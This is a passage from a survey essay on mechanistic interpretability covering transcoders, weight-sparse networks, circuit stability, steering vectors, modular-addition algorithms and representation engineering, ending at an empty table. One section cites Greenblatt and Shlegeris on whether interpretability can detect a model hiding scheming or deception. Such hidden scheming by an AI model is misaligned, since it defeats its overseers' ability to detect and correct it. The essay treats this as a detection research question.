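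The replacement model may also reach the same output by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to a corrected copy and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model in which a cross-layer transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps because this reduced the sparsity penalty. The direct route from Dallas to Austin might be a shortcut in Haiku or a product of this effect. The California experiment is more convincing than the graph because it changed the original model.

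An attribution graph explains a model's response to one prompt, so it supports a narrower claim than the circuit for choosing names does. It is evidence of localisation on that prompt, but researchers need many graphs to learn whether the same parts produce a behaviour in general. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have implemented the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which gives researchers more chances to find out. Others, including Arora and colleagues, trace circuits through the model's own neurons, so they don't need a transcoder.

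### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues, who found the quote-closing circuit, trained weight-sparse networks that are easier to take apart, rather than looking for better ways to analyse ordinary ones. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks involving Python code. They found each circuit by training a set of on-off switches to disable as many nodes as possible without making the model much worse. They then worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. One circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the variable appears later,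 a second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

A small circuit can still have many links to the rest of the network. The four main parts of the quote-closing circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood that circuit without knowing the task in advance. The parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. They doubt anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. On harder tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also had other functions.

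Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding more neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

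Researchers have also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to follow the ordinary model's computation layer by layer, with simple "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the two kinds of model represent at least some things in corresponding ways.

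*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. It also cautions that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Weight-sparse models provide the clearest evidence that a language model can satisfy decomposition, localisation and legibility at the same time. But their designers trained them to have these properties, so they are weak evidence about networks trained without that aim. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, then check whether larger models contain the same patterns. They accept that this may fail, because more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

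## Whether a mechanism holds on new inputs and in new models

Researchers usually work out a circuit by studying one model on one kind of prompt. The stability claim is that their explanation also holds elsewhere. If the explanation fails on new inputs to the same network, it was wrong or incomplete from the start, since the weights have not changed. If it fails in another model, it may still be right about the first one, but researchers will have to repeat the work for each model. If it fails after further training, it is out of date, and developers cannot rely on it for a model they keep updating.

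### One neuron on different kinds of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what neurons in BERT's last layer meant by looking at the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

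Any one of these lists would have looked like good evidence that the neuron had a single meaning. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and sentences close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore resemble one another within a collection but have little else in common across collections, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

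Some directions did track something more general, such as how often a particular word appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a steady relationship of this kind in 27% of the neuron-word pairs they checked in the novels, but only 7.4% had one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector, not units inside an MLP. There was little reason to expect such coordinates to have individual meanings, so the result is weak evidence against the recent claims about MLP neurons. It is better evidence against labeling neurons and features by looking at the text that activates them most, which researchers still do.

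In November 2026, testingthewaters raised a similar concern about those recent claims. People wanted to reverse engineer models partly because models can behave in new and harmful ways in unexpected situations. If so, an explanation that works on ordinary text has been tested only on the easier cases, and the choice of text largely determines how hard interpretability looks. The post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It also suggests testing explanations on odd tokens that make models malfunction and on documents that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts. These tests are sensible, but nobody has reported results from them, so the argument does not show that the neurons would fail.

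### Circuits outside their original format

A circuit is easier to test systematically, because researchers can change one feature of the prompt at a time. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model converts the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter that labels it. Out of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, they found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter. Some of the heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it to the output.

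Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that each cluster represented a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels.

Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the prompt's opening sentence. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter, so they matched less strongly. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1 to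 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but Chinchilla did badly in that format anyway, so this result is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

According to the usual summary of Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between two names finds all the names, rules out any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this method should fail. In one set, they mentioned Mary a second time, for instance by adding that she was happy, before John handed over the drink. Both names then appear twice, so the method would rule out both, but the model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

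They also ran the 26-head circuit alone, with everything else fixed at its average activation, and measured the margin between the right name and the wrong one:

| Prompt | Whole model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain because of how researchers isolate it. Isolation leaves only the second "John" with a working path through the heads that detect repeated names. This does no harm on the original prompts, where "John" is the only name that repeats. In the new prompts both names repeat, but these heads detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always rules out John. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the second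 "John" and the second "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. These contained every head in the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections, with extra ones from the added words. Most of the heads also had the same functions as before. But the account of the method they carry out together failed, since the model must be using some information that the account leaves out.

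In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that circuits differ even among ordinary versions of the task. Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt and identifies the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the sentence began with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, the order of the names mattered less than the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

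The two groups in GPT-2 Small share many heads and signals, but one of the main name mover heads receives very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, that signal would mark the wrong name, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. "Copies the remaining name" fairly describes what the head does in both cases, but not how it finds the name.

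They saw something similar across languages. A multilingual model used the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many of the signals between them were specific to one language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits were harder to tell apart than the others, though this is suggestive at best because four languages give only six pairs to compare. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and 63% of them passed a statistical check in GPT-2 Small, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

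### Steering that works on average

If a steering vector captures a single internal property, adding it should push the model's behaviour the same way on every input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for that answer rose as they increased the vector's strength.

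On several of the sets, the preference moved the wrong way on almost half the questions. The average can still look like modest success. For example, if the preference rises by 3 points per unit of strength on half the questions and falls by 1 point on the other half, it rises by 1 point on average.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. Vectors worked better on some datasets when the target answer was option A and on others when it was option B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the training examples. These vectors may encode something other than the trait.

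They also applied vectors made with an ordinary prompt to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors still worked fairly well, though less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the ordinary prompt and the new one. This is a drawback because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

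Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the individual activation differences that researchers average to make a steering vector. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated answers that show the behaviour from answers that don't. If the differences point in many directions, their average may represent few of them. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Different styles of training prompt also produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to identify any one of them as the direction for a behaviour.

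A steering vector may seem not to transfer because no vector would have much effect in the new setting. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports tests of vectors meant to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the size of the effect depended mainly on the setting where the researchers applied a vector, not the one where they had made it. Vectors made from any of the datasets worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even vectors that had no effect on the data they came from.

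### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a good task for comparing networks because researchers understand it completely. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied placed numbers on a circle and added their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some used a different method. They called the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

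The Pizza method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock face, where 6 + 10 makes 4:

1. Place the two numbers on the circle, as the Clock method does.
2. Find the point halfway between them. For 1 and 3, this point lies towards 2 o'clock. For 6 and 10, it lies towards 8 o'clock, on the opposite side. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through 2 and 8, as if someone had cut a pizza along it.
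3. Double the angle of the midpoint. Two o'clock is 60° past twelve, and doubling that gives 120°, which is 4 o'clock. Eight o'clock is 240° past twelve, and doubling that gives 480°, which is also 4 o'clock.
4. Score each possible answer by how close it is to that position.

In the notation of the earlier formula, the scores for an answer *c* are

$$\text{Clock} = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$
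$$\text{Pizza} = \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It makes the Pizza method less sure of itself when the two numbers are far apart:

| Numbers to add | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 0.87 |
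| 6 and 10 | 8 o'clock | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | None, at the centre | 1 | 0 |

The method fails on the last pair because the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the sums of nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart because their midpoints are all close to the centre. The network handles this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

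Which method a network learns depends partly on its design. The Clock method has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers, which attention can do. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Networks with normal attention used the Clock, and networks whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight used the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two, the learned method changed fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seem to have used both methods at once.

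These networks all added perfectly, so ordinary accuracy tests could not have distinguished them. When a single circle was isolated in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who knew only about the Clock might have accepted this wrong explanation and attributed the remaining variation to noise.

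The two methods together cover only some of the networks. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for what counted as a circle, and only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers met it. Between 6% and 12% of transformers with two to four layers did. The researchers left the other methods for later work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no divisors to use this way, but a group of neurons can still favour numbers at roughly equal intervals. In one Pizza network, a group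 favoured numbers about four apart. Other groups used other intervals, and the answer was the number they all favoured. Clock networks showed the same pattern.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock and Pizza networks work differently. In a related dispute, two groups of researchers studied networks with the same design, trained on the same task, and disagreed about what they were doing.

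The network is given two ways of rearranging five cards and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a group. Modular addition is another example of a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. To score a possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The simplest such matrices are five-by-five grids of zeros and ones that record where each card goes. With these, the score is the number of cards that end up back where they started. Undoing the right answer returns all five cards, for a score of 5. The network's own matrices were slightly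 more compact. The Clock is a special case of this method in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that the network does not multiply matrices. On their account, each neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, such as all those that move card 1 to the fifth place. The neuron receives one number from each of the two rearrangements, and these numbers always cancel out if the combined rearrangement belongs to the set, and never otherwise. The network can identify the answer by combining enough of these checks.

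Both accounts could fit the same scores. Suppose a wrong answer puts three of the five cards in the right places. With the simple grids, the matrix method gives it a score of 3. The network would also give it 3 if it instead counted how many sets like "card 1 goes to fifth place" contain both the wrong answer and the right one. Chughtai and colleagues found that the matrix account explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, but the rival account predicts much the same scores.

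Stander and colleagues therefore looked for interventions that distinguish the two accounts. A standard neuron registers a mismatch between its two inputs only when their sum is positive. If the neurons check set membership, they should do better when they can register negative mismatches too. When the team replaced the neurons' usual function with an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the already tiny loss fell by a factor of millions. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. The researchers also could not find the matrix products in the neurons, except in the very simple case of whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

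This is good evidence for the set-checking account, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later described another circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and checked their explanation with mathematical proofs.

The dispute shows why it is hard to measure whether mechanisms are stable. To decide whether two networks share a mechanism, researchers need the right account of at least one of them, and that was difficult even here, where they could test every possible input. The dispute is not itself evidence that mechanisms are unstable, because it concerned how to describe one kind of network.

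Chughtai and colleagues also compared networks, and distinguished strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the same principles apply but each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Their results supported the weak form. Every network seemed to use matrices from the same family, but the random seed affected which ones it used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them.

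### During training and at larger scale

The main evidence about language models comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and others, 2024). According to Hu and colleagues' summary, the algorithms in circuits stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when the components carrying them out changed. For example, one head might copy the name at one point in training, and another might do so later.

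Some of these results concern the task of choosing between two names. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Tigges and others found a consistent circuit for this task in Pythia models of every size, though larger models used more components to do the same thing. The circuit differed from the one in GPT-2. Merullo and others found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 also shared a circuit.

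But a small model may lack the mechanism altogether. Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better than chance on multiple-choice questions when they scored the text of its answers, but it chose the right letter only 26% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time, so a study of only the smaller model could not have found the correct letter heads. They suspect that the skill appears late only because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

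A part's role can also take time to settle. Stander and colleagues followed one neuron that, after 100,000 training steps, already responded strongly to a particular set of rearrangements but irregularly to everything else. By 130,000 steps it gave almost the same response to every member of a set, and it changed little after that, so a description of the neuron at 100,000 steps would have been partly right.

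### Algorithms or parts

If algorithms persist when the components that carry them out change, perhaps explanations should be about algorithms. Hu and colleagues make a moderate case for this. They suggest that researchers may first find details of one implementation, while the stable organisation lies at a higher level. They see a parallel in sparse autoencoders, where individual features change with the random seed but the subspaces they occupy can remain the same. The argument resembles the one Putnam and Fodor made about brain states, but it concerns attention heads.

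Variation between models is a good reason not to expect a list of heads from one model to apply to the next. It is a weaker objection to studying parts, because researchers discovered the algorithms by studying parts. Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers, and Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart only by isolating circles in the embeddings and measuring how each input affected the scores. Hu and colleagues recommend moving back and forth between levels rather than abandoning the lower one.

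The heads can also be more stable than the algorithm they implement. In Nainani and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 Small kept using the same heads on prompts where the stated algorithm failed. It may well be that the true algorithm was stable and researchers had described it wrongly. But that explanation makes the claim that algorithms are stable hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the description.

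A more abstract description of a mechanism can also leave out details needed to predict how a particular model behaves. "An approximate Chinese remainder theorem" covers both Clock and Pizza networks, but it does not predict that a Pizza network will be least confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. A developer who wants to predict a particular model's mistakes needs the more specific description, and one who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which parts of that model produce it.

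### Comparing models without explaining them first

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their premise is that if two models share an algorithm, any network that implements one model's algorithm also implements the other's. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of the model it was made from or the other model. They measure similarity by how closely a linear transformation can map one set of activations onto the other.

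If the models use different algorithms, a variant should nearly always be closer to its parent. If they use the same one, it should be closer to its parent only about half the time. Sun and Toneva make *n* rounds of two comparisons, one for each model, and count the number of times, *s*, that the parent is at least as close:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. If the parent wins all of them, congruity is 1 − |2 − 1|, or 0. If it wins 105, congruity is 0.95.

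To check the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sorted the list first, and the other two counted. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

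Sun and Toneva then tried the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models choosing between two names. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches what earlier researchers found by tracing the circuits. There were exceptions, such as an unexplained resemblance between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium. Sun and Toneva suggest that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large.

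That would save a lot of work, but the method still depends on identifying the model's components. Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit to make the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, and they took that from the earlier studies. The comparison also covers only the 200 sentences they used for each test. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 Small identifies the name differently depending on the order of the names, so two models might match on one kind of sentence and not on another. And if the explanation of the small model is incomplete, as it was for GPT-2 Small, applying it to a larger model will carry over the same gaps.

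## The argument that networks are too complex to explain from their parts

Better tools might close gaps like these. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott doubt it, because they think the search for mechanisms misunderstands what kind of system a neural network is. Their case, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), has four main premises:

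1. Neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Scientists understand complex systems through higher-level regularities, without tracing the smallest parts.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
4. Edge cases are often where the danger lies.

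They conclude that people should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail, spend less on it and study networks from the top down. They also describe its track record as more than a decade of short-lived excitement with almost no returns. Their examples include the BERT neurons, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders.

Another of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced an output. In one test, the maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. That is a serious failure, but saliency maps were never meant to describe a mechanism. The claim of "almost no returns" is also too strong. Potts notes that discovering induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

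### Weather, brains and networks

The first premise is true on most definitions of a complex system. The second relies on comparisons with other sciences. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

Meteorologists ignore individual molecules for two good reasons, and neither applies to networks. Nobody could measure every molecule, but researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Air molecules are also much alike, so averages such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything a forecaster needs. Training makes neurons different, so averaging a neuron for Colorado with one for quotation marks would throw away the useful information.

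Researchers can already inspect everything involved in training a network, but networks are still complex. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* identifies this complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of how they learn.

Higher-level sciences also explain things by their parts. Forecasters explain the weather by fronts and areas of low pressure, and doctors explain high blood pressure by the heart, arteries and kidneys. The second premise is therefore a reason to look for larger parts. It would count against the reductionist assumption only if networks had no separable parts at any level.

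Hendrycks and Hiscott offer some evidence for that stronger claim. Models often behave much the same when researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take this to show that organisation matters more than individual components. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) goes further and calls such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

A network can keep working after losing a component and still be explainable from its parts. The processor that Jonas and Kording studied consists entirely of circuits, yet it could still run a game after losing any one of many transistors. Backup heads, which are parts of the network, likewise explain GPT-2 Small's resilience. However, these findings show that studying a component in isolation can miss what other components would do without it.

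In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to have separable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. One of his examples is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 30° and 10°, and another has two at 20° and 12°. The cubicles in each room soon even out, at 20° in the first room and 16° in the second. Much later, both rooms reach 18°. Someone predicting the early changes in one room can ignore the other, and predicting the later changes requires only each room's average.

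Simon thought that many natural systems have this structure because complicated things evolve faster from parts that are stable on their own. Training instead adjusts all of a network's weights together, and each layer can use the output of every earlier layer. Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Even in the weight-sparse models, the quote-closing circuit was fairly self-contained, but the bracket-counting circuit had far more outside connections.

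A reader's comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, suggests a related thing to look for. Researchers could search for a small set of variables, *B*, that "screens off" one part of a system, *Y*, from the rest, *R*:

$$P(Y \mid B, R) = P(Y \mid B)$$

Once someone knows *B*, learning about *R* doesn't help them predict *Y* any better. In the adding network, the running total *h* screens off the digits from the answer. If *h* is 7, it makes no difference whether the digits were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. In a transformer, the residual streams after any layer together screen off everything before it, but they contain thousands of numbers for every token. It would be more useful to find a handful of numbers that screen off everything before them for one behaviour. The commenter thinks the screening would have to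 be about 99% accurate, but that such findings would be valuable even without a full mechanism because they rule out so many possible interactions.

### How short an explanation has to be

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. They cite a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

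This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a single behaviour may have a short explanation even if the model doesn't. For example, a table of every sum with a modulus of 113 has 12,769 entries, but the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" fits on one line. A long explanation can also be useful, because readers can look up the part they need, as they would look up how kidneys work in a medical textbook.

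*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao, who also worked on the weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. A commenter replied that no person could hold in mind all the detail a model has absorbed from the world. Someone could study only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. Short explanations can therefore support claims about what a circuit does much better than claims about what a model will never do.

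The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, concerns whether people could understand a model's concepts at all. Let *C*_M be the concepts a machine uses and *C*_H the concepts people already understand. People could learn some of the unfamiliar ones with effort or a good translation. Those they could never understand are alien concepts, *C*_A:

$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

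The principle covers any intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge" that falls within "some explanatory complexity class". A network has implicit explanatory knowledge if its internal workings contain reasons for its answers, as those of the running-total network do. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak version is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

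A single alien concept that was important to a model's behaviour would refute the strong version. Refuting the weak version would require showing that most of the important behaviour is beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves the weak version or argues against it convincingly enough.

Either refutation would be hard to obtain in practice, because failing to understand a concept doesn't prove that nobody ever could. Modular multiplication looked too complicated to understand until someone described it with discrete logarithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also don't define the complexity classes, specify how to measure "most", or argue that the principle is true. The field needs the principle to be true, but that is no reason to reject the complexity argument. The two could both be right, since an explanation might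 be understandable with unlimited time but too long for anyone to use.

AI agents might make long explanations usable. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that language models could explain larger and more complex patterns to people than earlier methods could, though with a risk of hallucination. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) considers letting people query and edit a model in ordinary language, but cautions that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what happens inside it.

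Gao suggests checking explanations by replacing real activations with predicted ones, as Tigges and colleagues did with neurons. This doesn't require anyone to read or trust the explanations, and it could test millions of them at once. But the result is an average, so a mistake that matters only in rare cases would barely affect it.

### What the unexplained part could contain

Greenblatt and Shlegeris put numbers on this problem in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. One way to score an explanation is to replace the model's computation with what the explanation predicts, then see how much of the model's advantage over a crude predictor remains:

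$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{crude}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L* is the loss. Suppose a crude predictor has a loss of 5, an older model 2.06 and a newer model 2.00. The older model achieves 98% of the newer one's improvement over the crude predictor, so an explanation of the newer model could score 98% without explaining anything the older model couldn't do. They roughly estimated that at about 98%, GPT-4's performance would fall to GPT-3.5's, so they argued that explanations of large models need to reach about 99%.

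Explanations at the time fell far short of 99%. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating certain words. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Nanda expected models to contain many "boring heuristics" and thought 99% was unrealistic, but suggested that the important differences between models might be concentrated in a few places. Sceptics doubted that anyone could explain those places well without understanding the rest.

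Even a complete explanation might not be enough, because it could be a huge program in which every line makes sense but the lines interact in ways nobody foresees. The sceptics therefore thought that even successful interpretability would be unlikely to reduce the odds of hidden scheming by more than a factor of ten. They thought it could much more easily provide strong evidence that a model *was* deceptive, for instance by finding inputs that make it misbehave.

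The fourth premise is therefore strongest when the aim is to rule something out, and weaker when the aim is to find a problem, because a short explanation sometimes predicts the edge cases. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket-counting circuit predicted that it would fail on long lists, which a summary of the model's typical behaviour would have missed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things makes learners look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. That is a good reason to test explanations on unusual inputs, but the finding applies equally to higher-level explanations.

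### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Zou and colleagues present it as a top-down alternative to circuits, a contrast they borrow from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thinking by the connections between particular neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the Hopfieldian view treats the brain's state as a point moving through a space with fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

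The circuit and population accounts differ in how they explain experiments where monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. On the circuit account, neurons in one region respond to motion in a particular direction and send signals to a second region, where other neurons add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second region don't add up evidence individually. The evidence adds up only in their combined activity, so the population account explains the choice by how that activity changes over time.

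Supporters of the population view still use neurons and their connections to explain, at a lower level, how the population's behavior arises. Neuroscientists have also tried to bring the two views together, as in CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023).

Zou and colleagues' basic method for finding a representation has three steps:

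1. Give the model varied texts and ask about a concept, for example by ending each prompt with "The amount of truthfulness is".
2. Save the activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. Pair the activations, subtract one from the other, and find the direction along which these differences vary most.

They call this direction, *v*, the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The dot product of *v* with the activations on a new text, *R*, then estimates how strongly the concept is present. To change the model's behaviour, they can add *v* to the activations, subtract it or remove it altogether:

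$$R' = R - \frac{R \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

If *R* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction, so they also tried running each input with two contrasting prompts and using the difference between the resulting activations, which controlled the model considerably better.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table compares three ways of getting an answer from Llama 2 chat models: choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, asking the model how truthful each option is, and using a reading vector. The ranges cover results for vectors made from three sources of examples.

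| Model size | Most likely option | Asking the model | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
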